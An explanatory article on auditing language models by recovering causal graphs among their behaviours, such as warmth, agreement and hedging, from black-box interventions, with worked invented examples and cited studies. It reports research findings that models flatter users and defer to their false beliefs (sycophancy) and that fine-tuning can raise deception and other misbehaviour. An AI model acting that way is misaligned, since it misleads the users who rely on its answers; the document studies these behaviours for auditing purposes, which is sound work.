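# Recovering causal graphs among a model's behaviours from black-box interventions, and when the recovered graph is unique

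## Causal graphs and black-box access to a model

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics and machine learning that tries to work out from data which variables in a system influence which others. It usually produces a causal graph, which has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Researchers built the methods for sciences such as genomics and epidemiology, where experiments are often expensive, slow or unethical. Researchers can also apply these methods to a large language model, using measured properties of its outputs as the variables. These behaviour variables could include the share of replies that endorse the user's opinion or a score for how cautious the wording is. With a correct causal graph of behaviour variables, an auditor could predict which other behaviours will change when a developer changes one of them.

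Many auditors have only black-box access to the model. They can choose inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the weights (the numbers learned in training) or the internal activations (the values the model computes while producing a reply). How much of the causal graph they can recover, and when only one graph fits what they observe, depends on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

### One case: warmth, agreement and hedging

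Suppose a developer makes a model warmer. Will it also agree more with its users and hedge less, and by what route?

There is good experimental evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it agree more with users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, meaning they trained them further, on 1,617 real conversations in which the assistant's replies had a warmer tone but, as far as possible, the same content. They confirmed the change in tone with an automatic metric that compares how likely a text is after openings such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after ones such as "The stranger said". The warm models answered factual questions wrongly 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user stated a false belief alongside the question, warmth training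 added 11 percentage points to the error rate. Researchers call such deference to a user's opinion sycophancy.

It is much less clear how training for warmth raises error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest that warmth and honesty may often conflict in human conversation, or that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. Another possibility is that fine-tuning itself raised the error rates, regardless of tone. To test this, they fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with cold, terse replies, and error rates mostly held steady or fell.

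Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control and reached a different conclusion. They fine-tuned three smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, with the original replies unchanged. Reliability fell about as much as it did with warm replies, and sometimes more. On a sycophancy test, one model resisted the user's view in 6.4% of cases before training, 4.1% after tone-neutral training and 4.4% after warm training. These rates are so close to zero that the test could detect little further decline. The other results do not fully rule out harm from warmth. When Shi and colleagues used training data closer to the test tasks, warm replies cut one model's honesty score from 0.50 to 0.27, while replies whose tone suited the task cut it to 0.42. The two teams' findings can both be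 right, because one compared warm replies with cold rewrites and the other compared them with unchanged replies.

The effect of warmth also depends on how a developer induces it. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects from system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) than from fine-tuning. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), sycophancy rose with the persona's agreeableness in 9 of 13 models, but most models were less sycophantic with a persona than without one.

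Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models the same Reddit posts with and without a note that the user had lately been feeling, for example, sad, lonely or content. Expressed empathy rose significantly in all 49 pairings of model and emotional state, and hedging rose significantly in 35. The models also dropped critical verdicts more often. For lonely users, the rate at which they withheld a criticism they had made when the same post was presented as a third party's story rose by 12.9 points on average. Because the user's mood changes several behaviours at once, those behaviours would correlate even if none influenced another. However, replies that agreed with the user hedged less than those that disagreed.

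### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Sorting out such possibilities takes a notation that keeps influence apart from correlation. The standard one is the structural causal model, which Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces back to the geneticist Sewall Wright's combination of equations and diagrams in the 1920s. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives the definition as four components:

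- a set U of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines;
- a set F of structural equations, one for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and its own exogenous term;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the exogenous variables.

The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every other variable in its equation. If no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A DAG rules out feedback. This restriction matters for multi-turn conversations, where an agreeable reply may change what the user writes next.

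An intervention that sets X to x from outside replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pearl writes this intervention as do(X = x) and the resulting distribution of Y as P(Y = y | do(X = x)). On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows that point into X, which *Causality, mediation and time*, following Pearl, calls surgery. Setting a variable outright is the cleanest kind of intervention, but auditors of language models often have to use weaker kinds.

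### Direct and total effects in an invented example

The following example is invented, and its coefficients describe no real model. Let W be the warmth of a reply, A its agreement with the user and H its hedging, each on a scale where zero is the model's average. Suppose that

W = U₁

A = 0.8W + U₂

H = −0.5A + U₃

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent noise terms with mean zero. The graph is the chain W → A → H. Warmer replies agree more, and replies that agree more hedge less.

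The total effect of one variable on another is its effect along all paths together. To find the total effect of W on H, substitute the equation for A into the equation for H:

H = −0.5(0.8W + U₂) + U₃ = −0.4W − 0.5U₂ + U₃

The average of H under do(W = w) is therefore −0.4w, where −0.4 is the product of the two coefficients along the path. Each extra unit of warmth lowers hedging by 0.4 on average.

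The direct effect of one variable on another is the effect that remains when all other variables are held fixed. If A is fixed at a value a while W varies, the equation for H becomes H = −0.5a + U₃. This equation does not contain w, so the direct effect of W on H is zero. Warmth affects hedging only through agreement, so a developer of this imaginary model who wanted warm replies with the old amount of hedging would have to intervene on agreement.

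Whether an effect is direct always depends on the chosen variables, as Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) note when they define a causal graph in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. An auditor who never measured agreement would draw the two-node graph W → H and report a direct effect of −0.4. That graph would be correct for those two variables.

In linear systems like this one, the direct effect is the coefficient on the arrow, and the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In nonlinear systems, the direct effect can depend on the level at which other variables are held. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has a direct effect on recovery when aspirin is fixed at a normal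 dose, but none when it is fixed at zero. Similarly, a model's warmth might reduce hedging only in replies that disagree with the user. The direct effect of W on H would then depend on the level at which the auditor holds A, so a report of the effect would have to state that level.

Ibrahim and colleagues made a partial separation of this sort with real models. Their warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and shorter replies were wrong somewhat more often, so warmth might have raised errors only by shortening the replies. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth training only from 7.43 points to 6.99, which suggests that little of the effect comes from shorter replies. Because the team observed length rather than setting it, the estimate is sound only if nothing else affects both length and error.

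### Confounding and the two kinds of data

Observational data are records of variables as they occur. In the example, an auditor would collect replies to many prompts and score each reply for W, A and H. Interventional data come from a system after someone has deliberately changed one of its variables. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, describe the difference as one between recording data and controlling it.

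Recorded replies and interventions can give different answers about how warmth changes with hedging. Let all three noise terms have variance 1. Among recorded replies, those with one extra unit of hedging are on average 0.28 units less warm (the covariance of W and H, −0.4, divided by the variance of H, 1.41). If the auditor instead forces hedging up by one unit, warmth does not change, because no arrow leads from H to W.

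Confounding is the mixing of a causal effect with a correlation that a common cause produces. Consider a rival to the example in which warmth has no influence on agreement. The user's distress S, with variance 1, drives both:

W = √0.8 S + noise of variance 0.2

A = √0.8 S + noise of variance 0.84

H = −0.5A + noise of variance 1

If S and all the noise terms are independent and normally distributed, this system gives W, A and H exactly the same joint distribution as the original chain. The variances and covariances match, including covariances of 0.8 between W and A and −0.4 between W and H. An auditor who recorded only those three variables could not distinguish the two systems, even with a million replies from each. But raising warmth by one unit lowers hedging by 0.4 in the original and has no effect on it in the rival, so a few hundred replies with W set at two different levels would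 be enough to tell them apart.

Pearl explains in his 2009 survey that a probability distribution contains no information about how it would change under new conditions, so every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. With suitable assumptions, observational data can still narrow the candidate graphs to a set called an equivalence class, and occasionally to a single graph.

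With a language model, an auditor can control for distress of the kind that Li and colleagues studied, because it reaches the model through the prompt, which the auditor writes. Sampling many replies to one fixed prompt holds the user's apparent mood constant, so mood cannot create a correlation between behaviours. Sampling this way does not, however, remove common causes inside the model, such as an internal state that affects a whole reply and varies from one sample to the next.

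### What black-box access permits and what it hides

An auditor with black-box access can choose any prompt, including the system prompt where the provider allows it, and sample as many replies as the budget covers. Few experimental sciences allow comparable access to their subjects. Pearl points out in his paper on direct effects that some causal quantities would require testing the same patients both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. With a model that has no stored memory, the auditor can run the same prompt a thousand times under each condition without earlier trials affecting later ones. Each reply is still a random draw, so unless the interface lets the auditor fix the randomness, the auditor can compare averages but not two versions of one reply.

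Some interfaces also let the caller write the opening words of a reply, which the model then continues. An auditor could begin every reply with a statement of agreement and measure how much the model then hedges. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change a model without seeing its weights.

Researchers who fine-tune a model through an interface cannot see or fully control some training settings. Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-4o, OpenAI's proprietary model, in this way. OpenAI did not disclose the underlying learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights, and customers could adjust it only through a multiplier. The team set the multiplier to 0.25 for the warm version and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was less stable. With their open-weight models, they could keep every setting identical and attribute any difference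 to the training text, but they could not do this with GPT-4o.

An auditor with black-box access cannot see the model's weights, its activations or, in most cases, its training data. The auditor may also be unable to see instructions that the provider adds to every conversation, or to tell when the provider has replaced the model without changing its name. If the instructions or the model change during data collection, these changes can be hidden common causes of several behaviours.

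### The model as discoverer and the model as object

Much of the literature that joins language models with causal discovery uses the model to help find the causal structure of something else, such as medicine or an economy, rather than of the model's own behaviours. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) tells a model that it is an expert and asks it which of two real-world variables causes the other, with "no relationship" and "do not know" among the options. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), a model answers whether one variable would change under an intervention on another, and a separate algorithm uses the answers to weigh candidate graphs.

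Here the model is the object of study. The auditor wants a causal graph of the model itself, and the data are measurements of what it does. This task is easily confused with using a model to discover causal graphs of other systems, because both use the words "intervention", "graph" and "do". If an auditor asked a model whether it would agree more if it were warmer, the reply would be text about the model, with the same standing as its opinion on what causes asthma, and the auditor would not have intervened on warmth. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that a language model's suggestions about causes are not causal evidence, since they may come from the data, from common belief in the training text, from the wording of the prompt or from invention. They are writing about models used as discoverers, but the argument holds equally when a model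 describes its own conduct.

Studies of the model as object also differ in what their nodes stand for. In Sani and colleagues' work on image classifiers, the nodes are features of the picture, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and the classifier's prediction. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, aim to graph the model's own inference rather than the outside world. Their nodes are concepts that the model perceives in a text, such as a headache in a patient's description, and the class it then predicts. Neither is a graph among behaviours like that of W, A and H, where every node is a measured property of the model's replies. The two roles can also overlap within one study. The model that Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues analyse also proposes the concepts, labels the texts and writes the altered versions that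 serve as data, so an arrow in their graph may partly reflect how the model labels its own rewrites.

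## When two behaviours count as separate variables

An arrow from one behaviour to another makes sense only if the two could vary separately. Auditors of language models can easily overlook this because they usually score several behaviours from the same text. When a model declines to write an essay, the reply is short because the essay is missing. An auditor who scores both refusal and length will find a strong link between them, but that link follows from what a refusal is, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

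### Independent fixability

The philosopher Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, requires a cause and its effect to be distinct variables. Woodward's test is independent fixability, which requires that it be possible to set each variable to any of its values while every other variable is held at any of its own. This only has to be conceptually and logically possible. A long refusal is not a contradiction, for example, even if an auditor doesn't know how to make a model produce one. But if the auditor counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, the refusal rate and the compliance rate are the same variable, because raising one necessarily lowers the other.

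A score computed from other scores also fails the test. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and also reported the average of the eight changes. If deception rises and the other seven stay the same, the average rises by an eighth as much. This follows from the definition of an average, so an arrow from deception to the average would wrongly present it as a causal effect. Dong points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that when two variables are logically related, the effect of one on the other is undefined, so more data cannot help to estimate it.

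### Ambiguous manipulation

Two variables can be distinct and still have no single effect to estimate. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show this with a hypothetical example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Their invented risks are:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
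|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

When a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the patient's risk becomes 0.8 if the treatment leaves LDL high and 0.1 if it leaves HDL high. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when, as here, the chosen value does not determine the values of the underlying causes. A randomised trial would measure the risk only under the drug or diet it used, and its data would not show that another treatment with the same target could have the opposite effect. Observational data don't give the risk under either treatment. In the example, 20% of the population has high HDL and, independently, 40% has high LDL, so people with medium total cholesterol have an average risk of about 0.61.

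Whether an effect is ambiguous depends on the outcome as well as the cause. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that both ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol give a heart disease risk of 0.3. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone remains ambiguous. Woodward's idea of a cause includes the requirement that setting a variable to a value should have the same effect, or very nearly, however the value comes about.

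Allowing for ambiguity makes causal discovery less informative. In the original example, Spirtes and Scheines list twelve questions about how changing one variable affects another. Ideal data are enough to answer six of them if every manipulation is unambiguous, but only two if some manipulations may be ambiguous. Statistical adjustment does not recover the rest. As Dong explains, changing total cholesterol while holding HDL fixed means changing LDL, so the remedy is to replace total cholesterol with its parts, HDL and LDL.

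### Three pairs of behaviours

**Refusal and length** can be set independently on some prompts but not on others. Domingues and colleagues tell their graders to count a reply as a refusal no matter how long its explanation is, so a refusal can be any length. But a model cannot comply with a request for a thousand-word essay in twenty words. When the answer to a question is a single word, a model can comply in fewer words than it would need to refuse. To study a causal link between the two, an auditor should use prompts whose full answers are about as long as a typical refusal.

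Length is also ambiguous in the way total cholesterol is, because it counts both the words that answer the request and the words that do something else, such as warn or apologise. An auditor can bring a reply down to fifty words by cutting the warnings or by cutting the answer, and these cuts would affect a score for caution very differently.

**Agreement and factual error.** *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim. Sycophantic agreement therefore always contains an error, so it cannot be a cause of that error. Counting agreement with true claims as well does not remove the problem. Suppose a model agrees equally often with true and false claims on yes-or-no questions, and a share q of the claims are false. Agreeing is wrong when the claim is false and disagreeing is wrong when it is true, so the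 error rate is q among replies that agree and 1 − q among replies that disagree. If 90% of the claims are false, agreement appears to raise the error rate from 10% to 90%. If half are false, it appears to have no effect. The auditor's choice of claims therefore determines the apparent effect.

An auditor can avoid this by scoring the two behaviours on different material. For example, they could measure agreement on matters of taste, and error on factual questions where the user gives no opinion.

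**Warmth and agreement.** Warm disagreement and cold agreement are both easy to write, so this pair passes the test as long as the measure of warmth does not count agreement. It could, because phrases such as "you're right" sound warm, and it does if the scoring instructions reward a reply for validating the user's view. Manipulating warmth is also ambiguous, because a developer can raise it with sympathy, praise or informality, and these may affect agreement differently.

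### One reply, one model or many models

Claims about behaviours also differ in what counts as one data point.

| Unit of analysis | One data point | What "warmth raises agreement" means |
|---|---|---|
| One response | The scores of a single reply | A reply made warmer is more likely to agree |
| Average behaviour of one model | The model's rates under one setting, such as one system prompt | Raising the model's average warmth raises its rate of agreement |
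| Variation across models | The average scores of one model among many | Models that are warmer because of their training agree more as a result |

Some variables apply only to certain units. Woodward notes that a gas has a temperature but a single molecule does not. Similarly, a model has a refusal rate, while a single reply is either a refusal or not.

An arrow that holds for one unit, such as a single response, may vanish or reverse for another, such as a whole model. In an invented example, model A refuses 10% of requests and averages 50 words per refusal and 200 per answer. Model B refuses 40% and averages 80 words per refusal and 500 per answer. Within each model, refusals are much shorter than answers, but the model that refuses more also writes more overall, averaging 332 words per response against 185. If model A refused 40% of requests and nothing else changed, its average would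 fall to 140 words, whereas a developer who took the comparison between models as causal might expect it to rise.

Averages can also hide effects. Dong describes a cause that raises an outcome in half of a population and lowers it in the other half, so the average effect is zero. Warmth might have a zero average effect on agreement if it made a model agree more about personal matters and less about medical ones. A graph of the model's averages would then have no arrow from warmth to agreement, even though warmth affected every reply.

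Comparisons across models are usually observational. An auditor can collect scores from fifty models but cannot assign them to different training programmes, and models from one developer may share training data that affects many behaviours at once. Correlations between behaviours can also depend on how the models were fine-tuned. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned the same eight models on thirteen datasets and ranked the models by how much each behaviour changed. The rank correlation between the change in deception and the average change across behaviours was −0.19 after training on insecure code and 0.90 after training on incorrect science material. A single correlation would have hidden this difference, although eight models are too few for precise estimates, and including deception in the average raises the correlations.

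### Evidence that named behaviours are distinct

The most direct way to show that two behaviours are distinct is to change one and check that the other stays the same. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement (repeating a claim that is true) and exaggerated praise of the user. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activations over examples with and without it. They then added the difference between the two averages, the behaviour's "direction", to the activations as the model ran. In the larger of two Qwen models, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the network's layers, and changed the more affected of the other two by 1.0 point. Adding the praise direction in a Llama model changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by up to 7.9 points.

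The evidence is stronger for separating praise from agreement than for separating the two kinds of agreement. In the main experiment, the model started with almost no sycophantic agreement and agreed with every true claim. A direction that meant "agree more" would therefore have raised sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement at its ceiling, as the team observed. A harder test, on which the model already accepted much of the users' misinformation, partly addresses this problem. In that test, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed its target 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour, and the direction for genuine agreement changed its target 2.9 times as much.

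An auditor with black-box access cannot repeat these interventions, and the two kinds of agreement can look identical in the output. For that auditor, they are one behaviour variable, agreement, measured under two conditions that the prompt sets.

Domingues and colleagues took a statistical approach to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Their eight models and thirteen datasets gave 104 fine-tuned versions. For each version and behaviour, they expressed the rise in misbehaviour as a share of the room left for it to rise. They then subtracted each dataset's average and calculated the correlations among the eight behaviours. To summarise the correlations, they used an effective dimensionality, which for a correlation matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ to λ₈ is

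(λ₁ + … + λ₈)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₈²).

The effective number of dimensions is 8 if the eight behaviours vary independently and 1 if they all move together. It was 1.63 in the real data and 7.38 in data shuffled to break any real connection between the behaviours. One shared component explained 77.5% of the variation. Deception dominated the second component, and willingness to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons dominated the third.

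The eight behaviours can still be separate variables when the dimensionality is low, because strong arrows from one behaviour to the next or a common cause could each produce low dimensionality. A common cause is likely here. After the dataset averages are removed, much of the remaining variation is between models that fine-tuning changes easily and models that it changes little. A model that barely changes overall will barely change on any behaviour, and the average shift ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.001 for the least.

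The behaviours also often varied separately. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned versions with identical scores on a common eight-question test of misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 between the two versions.

### How shared measurement bias creates a false arrow

Two behaviours can also correlate because the same flaw affects both measurements. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality questionnaires and tests of risk-taking designed for people. Such questionnaires often contain forward items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues model an answer x as

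x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is a bias towards one end of the scale, and k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse ones. The average answer to forward items is then θ + b, and the average answer to reverse items is 2m − θ + b. A respondent with more of the trait scores higher on forward items and lower on reverse items, while a respondent with more of the bias scores higher on both.

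The covariance of the two averages across respondents therefore equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlations for five personality traits ran from −0.82 to −0.69 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. By this method, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% between people. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones but more biased than the average person.

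Suppose an auditor measures two unrelated behaviours across many models with forward items only. The scores are θ₁ + b and θ₂ + b, where b is the model's bias. If b accounts for 85% of the variance of each score, the scores correlate at 0.85, and a discovery algorithm would connect the two behaviours. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is less consistent across different types of test, so the correlation would be weaker between a questionnaire and a choice task.

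*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated questionnaires give stable profiles that differ between models, though the profiles also vary with the language of the test. This is consistent with Meyer and colleagues' finding that the bias itself is stable within a model, since a repeatable profile can still consist mostly of bias.

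Questionnaire answers are a poor substitute for scored replies. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about behaviours specific to language models, such as excessive refusal, and compared the models' answers with ratings of their open-ended replies. The answers' average correlation with human ratings was only 0.09.

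Scoring the replies brings in the grader's biases instead. Contreras found that the verbosity ratings given by language models correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. An experiment does not remove such a bias. Suppose that warmth has no effect on agreement, but that a grader mistakes some warmth for agreement and reports

agreement score = A + 0.3W.

If an auditor raises warmth by one unit, with perfect randomisation, the agreement score will rise by 0.3. Randomisation rules out common causes of warmth and agreement, but it doesn't prevent this false arrow from warmth to agreement, which arises after the model has finished writing.

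### What separate graders and reworded items can repair

Using a separate grader for each behaviour removes errors peculiar to one grader, such as scoring a reply higher on everything after a good first impression, but not errors that the graders share. Domingues and colleagues wrote separate scoring instructions for each behaviour, but the same two judge models, from different families, scored all eight behaviours, so a bias common to both could still contribute to the shared component.

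Contreras found a possible case of shared bias. On responsiveness, a broad measure of helpful engagement, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04) in a single test, and Contreras treats the pattern as suggestive. If judge models share a bias, comparing their ratings with each other won't expose it. Human ratings provide an independent check, as do simple programs for properties such as word count.

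An auditor can also test a grader directly by giving it pairs of replies that make the same claims in warmer and colder words. If the agreement score differs between the two replies, the grader is responding to tone. The average difference estimates the error, which is 0.3 in the example above.

Reverse-worded items remove a different error, the bias b that affects answers regardless of an item's content. With equal numbers of forward and reverse items, half the difference between the two averages cancels b and leaves the trait. An auditor can correct a grader's bias in the same way, by asking on some occasions how far a reply agrees with the user and on others how far it resists. This method doesn't remove a bias that depends on content. If a model gives whichever answer sounds more admirable, its answers reverse along with the items, and the bias is mistaken for a trait. Even a perfect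 grader can't remove a dependence that holds by definition, such as the one between agreeing with a false claim and being wrong.

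## What counts as an intervention on a behaviour

To find out whether warmth raises agreement, an auditor has to change warmth. With black-box access, the auditor can do this only indirectly, by changing the prompt, the first words of the reply or the fine-tuning data. If agreement then rises, warmth may have raised it, or the change to the prompt, reply or data may have raised it directly.

### The interventionist definition

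Some early theories defined causes through free human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why this was an inadequate basis and describes the notion of an intervention that Pearl and Woodward use instead. In Woodward's version, a manipulation I is an intervention on X with respect to Y only if

- I changes X;
- I affects Y, if at all, only through X;
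- I is independent of any other cause of Y that bypasses X.

Woodward also requires I to override the usual causes of X, but many methods of causal discovery drop this requirement.

Randomisation satisfies the third condition, because if a coin toss decides which prompt the model receives, the choice of prompt is independent of everything else. But it does not ensure the second condition, because a randomly chosen prompt can still affect agreement by several routes.

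Whether a manipulation counts as an intervention on a behaviour depends on the outcome being measured as well as the behaviour being targeted. An instruction to be warmer might affect the length of replies only through warmth, but affect agreement directly. The auditor needs some causal knowledge before the experiment to rule out such a direct effect.

### Hard, soft, off-target and unknown-target interventions

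*Interventions and Causal Inference*, by Eberhardt and Scheines, points out that research on causal discovery has concentrated on experiments that randomly assign values to one variable. It calls such interventions hard and contrasts them with soft interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions* describes soft interventions as the more realistic model in many settings.

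We can see the differences in the invented chain from warmth (W) to agreement (A) to hedging (H), where A = 0.8W + U₂ and H = −0.5A + U₃. Each intervention below targets agreement.

| Type | What changes | Arrow from W into A |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | A = a | Removed |
| Soft | A = 0.8W + 1 + U₂ | Kept, though its strength can change |
| Off-target | A = 0.8W + 1 + U₂ and H = −0.5A + 0.3 + U₃ | Kept here, but removed if the intervention on A is hard |
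| Unknown-target | One or more equations, but the auditor does not know which | Unknown |

The soft intervention raises agreement by 1 and so lowers hedging by 0.5. The off-target intervention also raises agreement by 1, but it adds 0.3 to hedging directly, so hedging falls by only 0.2. An auditor who overlooked the direct effect would estimate the coefficient as −0.2 instead of −0.5. If the direct effect were 0.5, hedging would not change, and the auditor would miss the arrow from agreement to hedging.

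An unknown-target intervention can be hard or soft and can have one or more targets. Some discovery algorithms can use such interventions by working out the targets from the data.

### An instruction to be warmer

A system prompt that tells a model to be warmer is at best a soft intervention, because the model can still respond more warmly to a grieving user than to one who asks about a spreadsheet.

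It may also be off-target. Every word of a reply can depend on the whole prompt, so the instruction can affect agreement without going through tone. In the text a model learned from, people described as warm may often validate what others say, in which case "be warmer" is partly an instruction to agree. Let I be 1 when the instruction is present and 0 otherwise, and suppose that

W = I + U₁

A = bW + cI + U₂

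The instruction raises warmth by 1 and agreement by b + c. If b = 0.8 and c = 0, warmth causes all of the rise in agreement. If b = 0 and c = 0.8, warmth causes none of it, and the instruction causes both behaviours directly. The average changes are the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot distinguish them by collecting more replies.

Adding "but do not agree more than you otherwise would" to a request for warmth does not solve the problem, because those words also act on agreement directly. A better test compares several instructions that raise warmth in different ways, such as through sympathy, informality or praise. If the instructions affect agreement only through warmth, and warmth has a single linear effect, the ratio of the increase in agreement to the increase in warmth should be the same for each instruction. Unequal ratios would mean that some instructions act on agreement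 directly or that the kinds of warmth differ in their effects. Equal ratios are weaker evidence, because all the instructions could share the same direct effect. For some systems, no set of prompts can determine which causal graph is correct.

The same difficulty arises with real models. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) put randomly sampled user profiles, with details such as age, employment and personality, before the prompts of nine models. Adding a profile affected both affective alignment and epistemic independence. Random sampling supports attributing each effect to the presence of a profile, but it does not show whether either behaviour influenced the other.

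### Persona prompts

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of character. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personas built from words describing an agreeable person, and compared them with default prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant". They measured agreeableness with a standard personality questionnaire. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model about a moral dilemma with no correct answer, asked again with a conflicting opinion from the user, and recorded whether the model changed its answer. They ran each test under several prompts, sampling temperatures and random seeds.

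The persona was strongly associated with self-reported agreeableness (β = 3.95, p < 0.001) but not with sycophancy (β = 0.03, p = 0.67). Han and colleagues used the scores to predict whether the persona was present, so these coefficients do not measure the persona's effects on the scores. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness, with the other questionnaire traits held constant, multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (e^3.95). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03.

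The sycophancy results are less uniform than they appear from these figures. Across three ways of writing the persona, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one value was significant at p < 0.001. Even the largest value corresponds to only 38% higher odds, while the coefficients for self-reported agreeableness ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4.

This result is evidence against a strong arrow from self-reported agreeableness to sycophancy. If there were one, such a large change in self-reports should have changed sycophancy too, unless the persona also lowered sycophancy in some other way. Han and colleagues did not measure the tone of the replies, so the result is not evidence against an arrow from warmth to sycophancy.

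A model's questionnaire answers can influence its behaviour on a later task in the same conversation, because they become part of the task's input. If the conversations are separate and the model has no stored memory, the answers can't affect the task, so any correlation must come from a common cause, such as the persona or the model's weights. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that the link between self-reports and behaviour collapsed when the two were measured in separate sessions. Personas changed the self-reports but generally did not restore the link, although they partly restored it for sycophancy.

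*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* seems to contradict Han and colleagues, since most of the models it tested were more sycophantic with more agreeable personas. This may be because Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with a default prompt, whereas the later study compared 275 personas with each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between a persona's agreeableness and sycophancy was 0.87, but the average sycophancy score was 0.05 with a persona and 0.36 without one. Adding a persona thus seems to lower sycophancy, but by less when the persona is more agreeable. A comparison with the default prompt measures only the net effect, which could be close to zero. The two studies also measured sycophancy differently, so this explanation is uncertain.

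In the later study, the agreeableness scores describe the personas in the prompts rather than describing the model's replies. The correlation is therefore between an input feature and a behaviour, and the personas also differed in other ways, such as occupation and communication style.

### Minimal edits of the user's message

A small edit to the user's message usually changes fewer things than a persona does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used such edits to build CHIVE, an automated system for explaining odd behaviour. The work came from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme. CHIVE works in four steps:

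1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single reply.
3. An AI agent runs 5–15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples 30 new replies and compares how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

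In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function's output can exceed "max": with the inputs 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

Renaming the parameters is a hard intervention on an input feature because the experimenter sets that feature directly. Such edits can still change other things as well, sometimes by accident. Karvonen and colleagues used a judge model to find edits that did this. In the five evaluation datasets, this check removed 6–10% of the claims that had passed the earlier filters. For Gemma, it reduced 1,433 claims to 1,294.

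They counted the claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. These limits suit a test with clear answers, but they are too coarse for recovering a graph. With 30 replies per condition and rates near 50%, the standard error of a difference is about 13 points, so an edit may have a real effect even when the claim is counted as false. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 400 replies per condition.

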